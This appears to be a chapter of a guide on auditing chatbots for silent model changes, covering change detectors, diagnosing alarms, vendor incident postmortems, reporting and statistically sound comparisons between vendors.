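Leshin and colleagues use embeddings for continuous monitoring. Their system sends 800 short requests for each fingerprint and adds up the distances between the old and new answers across all prompts. A permutation test gives a p-value for every new fingerprint, and the system accumulates the evidence as an e-process does. In trials with hourly checks, the system detected a change of model, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next fingerprint, but it needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. One drawback is that the system compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline until it signals a change, so a baseline that is unusual by chance affects all of those comparisons.

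| Method | What the auditor needs | What it compares | Requests per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | Text, fixed temperature | Tokens or characters, position by position | 250 |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | Log probabilities | Average log probability of each token | 10 |
| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues) | Text, temperature near zero, visible first token | Shares of nearly tied tokens | 15 |
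| Finite-choice fingerprints (Miao and colleagues) | Text | Shares of each choice | 250 |
| Meaning, by prompt (Rauba and colleagues) | Text and an embedding model | Similarity scores | Set by the auditor |
| Meaning, continuous (Leshin and colleagues) | Text and an embedding model | Distances between embeddings | 800 |

### How often services change

Chauvin and colleagues flagged the most suspected changes in their log-probability study, with 37 on 29 of the 189 endpoints. This is a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.2 if the changes were independent. Thirty-four of the suspected changes were on endpoints serving open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public.

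These changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the companies knows what happened. When the researchers asked some of the companies, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The alarm rule was improvised. Each hour, the software compared two adjacent windows of 24 answers and flagged a change if the distance between them was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above a fixed minimum. This strict rule should give few false alarms, but nobody has measured how many it gave or how many smaller changes it missed.

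The border-input study suggests a higher rate. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. With only eight events, the true rate could be from 1 to almost 5. At least one of the eight was not a silent update, because Together AI recorded in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. The two studies also covered different endpoints and used different rules.

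The number of changes detected depends heavily on what the detector counts as a change. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies that hosted the same open model, Kimi K2. Nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, while the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. The log-probability study found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, including on a pinned version of GPT-4o from August 2024. For that version, Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 different configuration codes in two months. The two studies covered different periods, but many of the differences between configurations are probably too small to matter, or at least too small to trigger a 12-standard-deviation rule.

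All the monitoring went through APIs, so none of these rates describes consumer chatbots. The monitoring detected no changes at OpenAI, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint per year.

### Objections

One complaint about change detectors is that harmless changes set them off. Leshin's system raised an alarm when Parasail replaced failed hardware, though users may not have noticed any difference. Chauvin and colleagues reply that any systematic change can affect research and software that rely on the service, so the company should disclose it. It is fair to expect this of a company that advertises a fixed version, but an auditor of public information needs to know whether the answers got worse.

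The underlying problem is the null hypothesis that the two distributions are identical, which is never quite true for a service that rotates through dozens of configurations. The auditor can build in a tolerance, as with the betting tests, or calibrate the detector on the service's ordinary fluctuations. For example, if the auditor measures the distance from a fixed reference on 20 ordinary days and nothing changes, the next day's distance has only a 1 in 21 chance of being the largest so far. In Bruckner's measurements, the typical distance was 0.14 between two samples from one model, 0.23 between the same model at two hosting companies, and 0.46 between two different models. But 10 of the 34 pairs of hosting companies were further apart than some pairs of different models, so no threshold perfectly separates harmless differences from a change of model.

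Mixed routing, in which a vendor sends only some requests to a new model, is a more serious difficulty because it shrinks the difference in proportion. Suppose the new model in the number example, which picks 7 half the time, handles 20% of requests. The share of 7s then falls from 80% to 74% instead of 50%, and the auditor needs about 770 answers on each date instead of 36 to detect the change with 80% power. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied model equality testing to a mixture of answers from large Llama models and their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than chance.

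A change may affect only some requests. At the peak of Anthropic's serving faults in 2025, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected. Larger samples make partial changes easier to detect, and an auditor can easily get them by pooling a week of daily checks. An auditor who has fingerprints of both models can also estimate the share of answers from each. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, the typical error for an equal mixture was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. The method assumes that the substitute is a model the auditor has fingerprinted, and that the vendor doesn't recognise the audit and route it differently.

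Most of the methods also depend on settings that consumer interfaces hide. ChatGPT's users can't set the temperature to zero, see log probabilities or limit an answer to one token. Many current models also reason before they answer, which may change how they choose a number. Bruckner excluded models whose hidden reasoning can't be turned off, and Miao and colleagues turned reasoning off or down where they could. Finite-choice questions and semantic tests are still usable because they need only text, but error rates measured through APIs may not apply to the consumer product, so the auditor has to estimate the false-alarm rate on the product itself.

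Running the detector through the same vendor's API is much cheaper, but an update to the API model may reach the consumer product on another day or not at all.

Finally, vendors can withdraw the information that a detector relies on. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 log probabilities per token in March 2025, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none. OpenAI and DeepSeek have no obligation to continue. An auditor who uses log probabilities should therefore also collect a small text-only fingerprint from the start.

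### A cheap detector and a full round

The practical solution is to use the detector only to decide when to run an extra audit round. In the public-information audit, the auditor could ask each of five finite-choice questions ten times a day through the consumer interface, using a fresh session each time. These 50 daily requests are very short, and software can score the answers without a judge. With ten answers per question, Miao and colleagues' test made the right decision in about 91% of cases for GLM-5.3, 98% for DeepSeek Flash and nearly all for the Claude and GPT models. A reference with 200 answers per question takes 1,000 requests, which is fewer than one weekly round. The auditor should spread these requests over several weeks so that the reference includes ordinary fluctuations.

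A well-calibrated test run daily at the 1% significance level gives three or four false alarms a year. If each one leads to an extra round of 1,200 answers, the audit grows by about 7%.

After an alarm, the auditor runs a full round the next day and compares its error rate with the baseline. Because the round collects new answers, the alarm that prompted it doesn't bias the result. If the error rate hasn't changed, the auditor records the date of the suspected model change and leaves the control chart as it is.

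The weekly rounds have to continue even when the detector reports no change. A faulty web source or a hidden instruction about one politician could make the answers to some of the 400 prompts much worse while the chatbot still gives 7 as its favourite number.

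## Finding the cause of an alarm and reporting it

When the error rate in the public-information audit jumps, the cause may be a change in the chatbot, the law, the web pages that the chatbot reads, the judge or the auditor's own software. The auditor should begin with the checks that could show the vendor is not at fault, which also take the least effort.

### Checking the audit itself

The auditor sends all 400 prompts again the next day, three times each. If the first round was a false alarm, the second has only about a 0.1% chance of crossing the upper limit of 11.5%. If the error rate has risen to 12%, that chance is 84%. The second round also gives a less biased estimate of the change. When the true rate is 10.5%, the rounds that cross the limit average 11.7%, so an auditor who published the first round's result would report more than three times the real rise.

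Some faults come and go, so a normal second round doesn't prove that the first was a fluke. The auditor should record the alarm as unconfirmed and send part of the panel every day for another week.

Sending many prompts quickly can itself change which model answers. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's help pages list a limit of 160 GPT-5.5 messages per three hours for ChatGPT Plus users, after which the service switches to a "mini" model without telling them. A round of 1,200 prompts spread evenly over a day stays just under that limit, at 150 every three hours. If one account sent them all in an afternoon, most of the answers would come from the weaker model.

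The auditor then compares the logs of the alarm round with those of a normal round, looking for error pages, truncated answers and changes in accounts, locations or settings. To rule out a change in the judge, the auditor has it re-score the anchor set and some saved answers from earlier rounds. The auditor can also run the same software on another company's chatbot. If both chatbots changed at the same moment, as two companies' models did in the 2024 election study, the auditor checks the software first.

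### Narrowing down the suspects

If only the time-dependent prompts got worse, the auditor checks the answer key first. If the time-stable prompts got worse too, a change in the world is an unlikely cause, and the auditor repeats some of them with search switched off. An error that disappears when search is off probably came from a web page.

Next, the auditor sends some of the prompts to a pinned version of the model through the API and compares the answers with earlier API answers. If only the consumer interface got worse, the vendor may have moved it to a newer model or changed its instructions, default settings or routing. The Claude Code problems of early 2026 would have shown this pattern. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three product changes that did not affect the API. If both the consumer interface and the API got worse, the fault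 may be in servers they share, because pinning a model version doesn't pin the hardware and software that run it.

Breaking the results down by topic can help find the cause of an alarm, but with ten topics, one will often look worse by chance. The auditor should therefore pick the suspicious topic from the first round and test it on the second. The service can also route requests to different models depending on the topic. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI's programming assistant Codex sends requests that look like hacking to the older GPT-5.2. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a user who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex noticed slower and different answers and found GPT-5.2 named in the response log. An auditor should save the model name whenever the service returns it.

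The timestamps help date the change. Suppose an update broke 20 prompts that the chatbot had always got right. In a round spread over a week, the 60 answers to those prompts arrive about three hours apart, and the update falls between the last right answer and the first wrong one. A gradual rollout or a fault in only some requests leaves no sharp boundary.

| Suspect | Typical pattern | Most useful check |
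|---|---|---|
| Model | Time-stable prompts change across many topics, often with a new style | Does an older pinned version still answer as before? |
| Hidden instructions | One topic changes, or the tone and length of all answers, in the consumer interface only | Compare with the API and any published system prompt |
| Routing | The same prompt sometimes fails, and failures cluster by account, hour or topic | Ask the affected prompts many more times |
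| Search results | New links appear next to the new errors | Switch search off |
| The world | Only time-dependent prompts change, often at several vendors | Update the answer key and re-score |
| Judge | The scores change but the answers look the same | Re-score the anchor set and old answers |

These patterns overlap. For example, a new system prompt can change answers on every topic, and a new model can be worse on only one.

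### Release notes and the vendor

An auditor who knows roughly when the change happened can check the vendor's release notes, status page and published system prompts. Intermediaries also keep records. For example, on July 20, 2026, GitHub (2026) reported on its status page that it was automatically rerouting requests for GPT-5.3 Codex because the provider was returning errors.

A vendor announcement that matches the date of an alarm is weak evidence of the cause when the vendor announces changes often. If announcements come at random, one every ten days on average, about half of all dates fall within three days of one. The content of the announcement also has to fit the alarm. A note about a new image tool wouldn't explain wrong answers on housing benefit.

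The last step is to ask the vendor. The auditor should send a few affected prompts with their answers and exact times, and ask separately about the model, the instructions, the routing and the search system, because a general question about "quality" is likely to get a general answer. Specific examples also help the vendor. Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making its 2026 repairs possible.

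### Five chatbots, twice a day for a month

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports three service changes found using only consumer interfaces. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by the last four US administrations and 15 hypothetical reforms. The configurations were Mistral's Vibe in its Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each received one prompt listing all the actions and another listing all the reforms, twice a day in fresh temporary chats. This produced 16,500 judgments, each with a score, a confidence rating and a short comment.

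Such questions have no answer key, so the study can show drift but not regression. Vasilyev also reran any prompt that a chatbot refused, so a change in refusals would not appear in the data.

The table gives the average difference between two scores for the same presidential action, on a scale from −5 to +5.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 | Mistral, 0.55 |
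| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 | Mistral, about 1.0 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 | The two Opus settings, 0.38 |

Most of these chatbots therefore changed less over a month than they differed from another company's chatbot on the same day. Two configurations gave the same action opposite signs in only 4.3% of same-day comparisons.

For every configuration, answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers from the same day. Daily drift could explain this gap, but so could the order of the items, which Vasilyev shuffled each day and kept the same for both of that day's runs. Only the next-day comparison therefore includes the effect of order. Vasilyev considers order the most likely cause, since one more day of news can hardly change the verdict on a law from 2010. The second run also immediately followed the first, so the two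 may have shared server conditions. The design can't fully separate these effects from the passing of a day. Shuffling the items before every run would have put the order effect into both comparisons.

After that first jump, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points over the next 24 days, except for Mistral.

Vasilyev also asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. Claude Sonnet 5 usually said January 2026, but on six days between September 18 and 24 it said August 2026. On those days its comments were 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested and their effects as smaller. Its scores for the presidential actions hardly changed. For comment length, a permutation test using all 475,020 ways of choosing six of the 29 usable days gave a p-value below 0.0001.

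Neighbouring days may resemble each other for other reasons, which would make such p-values too small. Better evidence comes from September 22, in the middle of the episode, when Sonnet again gave January as its cutoff and its comments and contestedness ratings also returned to normal. On September 28 it gave both cutoffs at different times of day, as one would expect if two configurations were in use.

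On September 27, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface, which renamed "incognito" mode "Temporary chat". The separate Think option disappeared the next day. Comments on the actions grew from 31 to 90 characters on average, and confidence in the scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. For five of the eight quantities that Vasilyev compared, the daily values after the switch were either all higher or all lower than those before it. Mistral described the migration in its release notes but didn't document which model the new Think mode used.

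**Claude Opus 5.** On five days from September 15 to 21, both effort settings gave more neutral scores. The share of zeros rose from at most 2.5% on other days to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other, and confidence fell by about half a point. The reported cutoff and the length of the comments stayed the same. The episode ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, but the published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July. Vasilyev doesn't know the cause.

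Vasilyev had found the five days by looking at the data, so testing those days against the others would have been circular. The test instead compared all days before the release with all days from the release onward, and 11 of 12 quantities differed at the 5% level. The release date did not come from the data, but the choice to split there was probably made after seeing the episode end, so the p-values are weaker evidence than they would be if the split had been planned in advance. Results on September 17, in the middle of the episode, were ordinary, so an auditor who had an alarm on the 16th and repeated the round the next day would have found nothing unusual.

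### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

Confirmation of a cause usually comes from the vendor. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models. In one, the routing system began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests on August 5 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 sent more requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

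The second fault, from August 25, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third fault came from a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. This depended on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

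Anthropic gives several reasons why it took weeks to find the faults. Its evaluations weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also produced contradictory complaints, and when complaints surged on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. On September 9, five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic published the dates of the first two resolved faults on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). An auditor looking there for an explanation in mid-August would not have found them.

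The misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. An auditor who queried Claude through Amazon or Google would almost certainly have missed a problem that affected many of Anthropic's direct customers.

### When only some requests fail

Suppose the chatbot in the public-information audit had a similar fault. To take invented error rates, misrouted requests go wrong 40% of the time and the rest 10%. With 16% of requests misrouted, the auditor sees

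0.16 × 40% + 0.84 × 10% = 14.8%

This is far above the chart's limit of 11.5%. At the earlier share of 0.8%, the error rate would be only 10.24%. Even a CUSUM would take about 38 weekly rounds to detect that increase, but this stage of the real fault lasted little more than three weeks. The 16% share was also for a single hour. If the share averaged 4% over the week, a round spread over seven days would show an error rate of 11.2%, which is within the limit.

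An average error rate of 14.8% doesn't show whether every user gets slightly worse answers or a few get much worse ones, but repeating each prompt can help. On the simplified panel from earlier, suppose the faulty servers always fail on a third of the prompts that the normal servers can answer, which produces their 40% error rate. If each request has a 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, about 81 of the 400 prompts will get both right and wrong answers across their three repeats, compared with 36 in a normal week. An update that broke 19 prompts completely would also raise the error rate to about 14.8%, but would leave the number of mixed prompts at 36.

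To confirm a mixture, the auditor picks 20 prompts that the chatbot always used to get right but has now failed at least once, and sends each one 50 more times. If the same faulty system causes all the failures, each prompt should fail about 8 times in 50, and that 16% rate estimates the share of misrouted requests. If the model has become less reliable, the rates will probably vary from prompt to prompt.

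The method fails if the faulty servers make mistakes at random, because each prompt's error rate is then lower and looks like ordinary unreliability. Sticky routing can also hide a mixture of faulty and working servers. In the 2025 fault, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. If a vendor instead tied each account to a server, all three repeats of a prompt could reach the same server, so the auditor should spread them over several accounts.

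If a conversation stays with the same system throughout, the auditor can ask for the model's knowledge cutoff in the same session, after both wrong and right answers. A consistent difference in the reported cutoffs between the two groups suggests that two systems are answering.

### Other searches by vendors

Anthropic's April 2026 account shows how an audit's design affects which faults it can find. One of the three changes was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted earlier reasoning on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. An audit that starts a fresh session for every prompt would not have triggered this bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

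Anthropic found the harmful system-prompt instruction by removing lines and rerunning a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. An outsider can't edit a consumer product's system prompt, but can roughly approximate this test by adding a leaked or published instruction to API requests.

A vendor can also find several causes instead of one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team assigned a group of engineers to test one hypothesis after another for a week. They found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Evaluations ruled out web search and recent prompt changes as causes. Users had also begun to connect more tools and to have longer conversations condensed more often, and performance fell with repeated condensing.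 Some of the decline therefore came from changes in how people used the product, which a fixed panel would not detect.

### What to report

A report should state the estimand in the first paragraph, followed by the dates, the interface, the type of account and the settings. It should give one interval for the fixed panel and another for the population of questions, and label each. It should list every deviation from the plan, such as a lost day, a reworded prompt or a new judge. If the service changed during the audit, the report should give separate results for the periods before and after the change, as Vasilyev recommends for the Mistral data.

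Vasilyev released all the judgments and the exact prompts, which suits a finished study. An auditor who will use the panel again should publish only retired prompts and their answers. The auditor can also publish a hash of the list of current prompts, which is a short code computed from the file. Editing the list would change its hash, so a matching hash later shows that nobody altered the list.

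The auditor should show the vendor the findings before publication and allow a fixed time to reply, perhaps ten working days. The vendor needs enough examples to investigate, but it may then fix only the answers to those prompts. The auditor should retire the disclosed prompts and test any fix with new ones on the same topic. The auditor should include the vendor's reply in the published report, or note that none came, and should not treat silence as an admission.

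The wording of the main finding should go no further than the evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The answers changed" | A difference on the same prompts that is larger than chance, confirmed with new answers |
| "The answers got worse" | A higher error rate, with a current answer key and an unchanged judge |
| "The service changed" | Changed answers to time-stable prompts, after ruling out the auditor's software and the web |
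| "The vendor changed the model" | The vendor's confirmation or a record such as a changelog |

For Sonnet, where the reported cutoff and the answers changed together, Vasilyev's paper suggests that users got a different model or configuration under the same name. For Opus, it describes the change but leaves the cause open.

For the invented fault, a careful summary could read:

> In the week of March 8, the chatbot gave wrong answers to 14.8% of our requests, up from an average of 10.0% over the previous 25 weeks. The 95% interval for this rise on our 400 prompts is 3.3 to 6.3 points. For all questions of this kind, we estimate an error rate between 12% and 18%. We used the public website on paid accounts, with search on and memory off. Many prompts got both right and wrong answers, which would fit a fault in some of the vendor's servers, but we have not confirmed the cause. The vendor told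 us it is investigating.

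## Comparing vendors fairly

To compare two vendors, an auditor sends both chatbots the same prompts and subtracts one error rate from the other, much as when comparing one chatbot on two dates. But which prompts get wrong answers varies more between two vendors' chatbots than it does from week to week for one chatbot. The vendors' products also work differently, so the auditor has to decide what counts as equal treatment.

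### A matched design

Suppose the auditor adds a second chatbot to the public-information audit. Both receive all 400 prompts 3 times, for 2,400 answers per round. For each repeat, the auditor picks a random time during the week and sends the prompt to both services within a few minutes, in random order. A court ruling or a rewritten government web page then affects both chatbots about equally. If the auditor tested one chatbot on Monday and the other on Thursday, a deadline that changed on Wednesday could look like a difference between vendors.

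States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes a first round of tests without this protection. The researchers collected Google's AI answers from September 5 to 17, 2025, and ChatGPT's from October 10 to 22. Errors appeared in 6.9% of Google's 216 answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's 281. These figures can't rank the two products, because the gap of 1.3 points is about half its standard error, even if every answer counts as independent, and the two sets of answers were collected about a month apart.

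The auditor should also access every chatbot in the same way, which often means using the consumer interface because it is the only one that all vendors offer. In ISD's voter test, software queried five models through an API, but analysts typed the prompts for Muse Spark by hand because Meta had no comparable API. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore say that Meta's results are not directly comparable with the others.

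Blind scoring matters even more here than in an audit of one chatbot, because a judge that is stricter with one vendor's answers will give two equally good products different scores. If the judge is an AI model, it should come from a company outside the comparison, since such judges can favour related models.

### Choices that can decide the winner

Testing products at their default settings shows which one informs ordinary users better. Testing with matched settings, such as the same system prompt and search tool for every model, shows which model does better under those conditions. An auditor of public information should normally compare free versions at their default settings, because that is what most people use. Even then, the result applies only to new accounts. MIT researchers studying how answers differ between users said it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about bias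 or accuracy, Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

Turning search off for every chatbot removes a large part of what users get, even though it looks fair. In ISD's test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the model hadn't searched. Some help also appears outside the answer. States United notes that Claude displays a banner sending people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter service. Auditors won't count the banner if they score only the answer's text or use the API, where it doesn't appear.

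The way an auditor counts refusals can reverse a ranking. Suppose chatbot A answers everything and gets 10% wrong, while chatbot B gets 6% wrong and refuses another 8%. B's failure rate is 14% if refusals count as errors, 6% if they count as successes, and 6.5% if the auditor drops them. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) describes an older test in which ChatGPT Search was the only tool to answer all 200 queries. It got 57% of them completely wrong, while Perplexity had the lowest failure rate at 37%. A tool can lower its share of wrong answers by declining uncertain queries, without answering any more queries correctly. The auditor should report refusals separately and decide in advance which figure determines the ranking.

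Topic weights can have the same effect. Suppose vendor A gets 5% of voting questions and 30% of benefits questions wrong, and vendor B gets 9% and 14% wrong.

| Share of voting questions | A's error rate | B's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 11.5% |

No set of weights is neutral. The auditor should fix the weights before collecting answers, base them on what people ask, and publish the rates by topic so that readers can apply their own.

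### The paired standard error

Suppose two vendors have error rates of 10% and 13% on the 400 prompts, each asked 3 times. If the auditor treats the two results as independent, each has a variance of 0.07/400, and the gap has a standard error of √(2 × 0.07/400) = 1.87 percentage points. The 3-point gap is then 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

But the results are not independent, because a question about an obscure rule tends to be hard for both chatbots. The auditor can use this by subtracting one chatbot's share of wrong answers from the other's on each prompt and averaging the 400 differences. The variance of that average has two parts:

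- The *prompts* contribute between₁ + between₂ − 2 × correlation × √(between₁ × between₂), where the correlation is between the two chatbots' underlying error rates on the same prompt.
- The *repeats* contribute (within₁ + within₂)/R, because the two chatbots' random variations are separate and add up.

The auditor adds the two parts and divides by the number of prompts. With a correlation of 0.7 and the audit's usual variances for both chatbots, this gives

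(0.06 + 0.06 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.06 + (0.03 + 0.03)/3) / 400 = 0.056/400

The standard error is 1.18 points, so the same gap is now about 2.5 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.011. The auditor can calculate this standard error without knowing the correlation, by dividing the standard deviation of the 400 differences by √400.

The two vendors' separate intervals run from about 7.4% to 12.6% and from 10.4% to 15.6%. Because they overlap, comparing them would hide the difference that the paired test finds.

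The calculation slightly understates the standard error because it uses a total variance of 0.09 for the second chatbot, whose 13% error rate implies 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.113. If both components of that variance grow in proportion, the standard error is 1.26 points and the p-value is about 0.018. For a claim about only these 400 prompts, the repeats are the only source of random variation, and the gap is about four standard errors with either variance.

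### Wang's measurements of noise

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the size of both parts for real models. (Sida Wang, of Meta, is not the Wang whose team compared APIs with chat interfaces.) Wang calls within-prompt variation *prediction noise*, between-prompt variation *data noise*, and their sum *total noise*. Wang's *all-pairs comparison* method calculates the noise in the difference between each pair of models tested on the same questions. The results cover more than 100,000 pairs on many tests, mostly of mathematics and programming.

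If each model answers each question once, the total noise (the variance of the difference) is usually close to accuracy × (1 − accuracy) for either model. For the public-information audit, this rule gives 0.09, and the formula above gives 0.036 + 0.06 = 0.096. Readers can therefore estimate the standard error of a gap between two published scores, even if the publisher gives no paired results.

Wang also found that paired prediction noise usually exceeds paired data noise. With about 1,000 answers from each model to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Models with similar accuracy tend to do badly on the same questions, probably because companies train them on similar data with similar methods. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels that shared difficulty, but the random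 variation in both models' answers remains.

The gain from pairing and averaging can be large. HumanEval is a programming test with only 164 problems. For two typical models with about 50% accuracy, Wang gives these approximate figures:

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
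| Paired, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

In another example, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using 500 software problems. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem. It rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged the results of five successive saved versions from each run.

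Repeats therefore help more when comparing vendors than when estimating one error rate. For a single chatbot in the public-information audit, the between-prompt variance is twice the within-prompt variance, so repeats soon stop helping. For the difference between two vendors, the prompts contribute only 0.036 to the variance, while the repeats contribute 0.06/R, where R is the number of repeats per prompt.

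| Repeats per prompt | Standard error, one chatbot | Standard error, gap between two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 points | 1.55 points |
| 3 | 1.32 points | 1.18 points |
| 10 | 1.25 points | 1.02 points |
| Unlimited | 1.22 points | 0.95 points |

Repeating each prompt three times instead of once narrows the interval by 12% for a single chatbot and by 24% for the gap between two chatbots. If a prompt costs 20 times as much as an answer, the best number of repeats is about 3 for a single chatbot and about 4 for a comparison, even though each repeat in a comparison needs two answers.

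Whether prediction noise exceeds data noise depends on the correlation and on the models' settings. In the public-information audit, data noise would be larger if the correlation were below 0.5. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while total noise was about the same. Wang used only tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, and did not adjust for groups of related questions. An auditor should therefore measure both kinds of noise in a pilot.

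### Many vendors and uncertain ranks

Comparing every pair of vendors takes 3 tests for three vendors and 15 for six. If all six are equally good and each test uses the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is more than a third.

Holm's 1979 correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. When a p-value exceeds its threshold, the auditor stops and treats that pair and all remaining pairs as unresolved.

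Three vendors make three pairs, so the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/3 = 0.0167. The gap between 10% and 13% is still significant at p = 0.011, but only narrowly, since the more conservative p-value of 0.018 would be above the limit. Six vendors make 15 pairs, which lowers the limit for the smallest p-value to 0.05/15 = 0.0033, and the gap is then significant only if at least 11 other pairs have passed before it.

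A ranking should show this uncertainty. To get an interval for a vendor's rank, the auditor counts how many vendors are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. The best possible rank is one more than the number of better vendors, and the worst possible rank is the total number of vendors minus the number of worse ones. Suppose six vendors have error rates from 10% to 15%, and every gap has a standard error of 1.18 points. After Holm's correction, only the 5-point gap and the two 4-point gaps are significant.

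| Error rate | Rank by score | Interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 11% | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| 12% | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| 13% | 4 | 1 to 6 |
| 14% | 5 | 2 to 6 |
| 15% | 6 | 3 to 6 |

Real leaderboards have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues' ranking left the order of many neighbouring entries unresolved. One error bar per vendor won't solve this, because each pair of vendors has its own correlation.

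### Vendor effects and topic effects

A mixed model estimates all vendors and topics together. For yes-or-no scores, it describes the logarithm of the odds of an error as a sum:

log odds of an error = average + vendor + topic + vendor-by-topic + prompt + prompt-by-vendor

The vendor-by-topic term describes a chatbot that is unusually good or bad at one topic. The prompt terms are random effects, meaning the model treats them as draws from a distribution and estimates its spread. The prompt-by-vendor term is easy to forget, but omitting it amounts to assuming that a hard prompt is equally hard for every chatbot, which makes the interval for the gap between vendors too narrow.

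HiBayES, the software by Luettgau and colleagues, fits Bayesian versions of such models. Its main advantage is *partial pooling*, which pulls noisy estimates for small groups towards the overall average. Suppose B's error rate is 3 points higher than A's overall but 12 points higher on one topic with 40 prompts. The topic's gap has a standard error of √(0.056/40) = 3.7 points. If the true gaps typically differ from topic to topic by 2 points, the best estimate for this topic is

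3 + (2² / (2² + 3.7²)) × (12 − 3) ≈ 5 points

If the topics typically differ by 6 points, the estimate is about 9.5 points. The model estimates this typical difference from the data on all the topics.

Luettgau and colleagues argue that such a model needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates everything at once. Partial pooling makes extreme false differences less likely, but it does not guarantee a 5% limit on false findings, and the result depends on the priors and on whether the model fits. The auditor also has to check that the fitting procedure has converged. For two vendors with complete data on the same prompts, the 400 differences are enough. A mixed model is worth using when there are many small topics or when outages leave gaps in the data.

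ISD's results show both kinds of effect. No model exceeded 70% accuracy on Arizona, and five of the six gave an outdated deadline for correcting a mismatched signature. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard for all the models to find, which would appear as a topic effect in a mixed-effects model. Accuracy on Ohio ranged from 30% to 83%, which points to differences between the models and would appear as a vendor-by-topic effect.

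### Showing that two vendors do not differ

A statistically insignificant gap between two vendors doesn't show that they are equally good, because a small audit would miss most differences. An equivalence test instead starts by assuming that the vendors differ by at least a stated margin, and requires evidence against that assumption. In the usual version at the 5% level, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin.

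With a standard error of 1.18 points, the interval extends 1.95 points either way. The audit's plan sets the smallest change that matters at 5 points. With that as the margin, two equally good vendors pass 99% of the time. They pass 63% of the time with a margin of 3 points and 4% of the time with a margin of 2. Reaching 90% power for a 2-point margin takes about 1,500 prompts, each asked 3 times.

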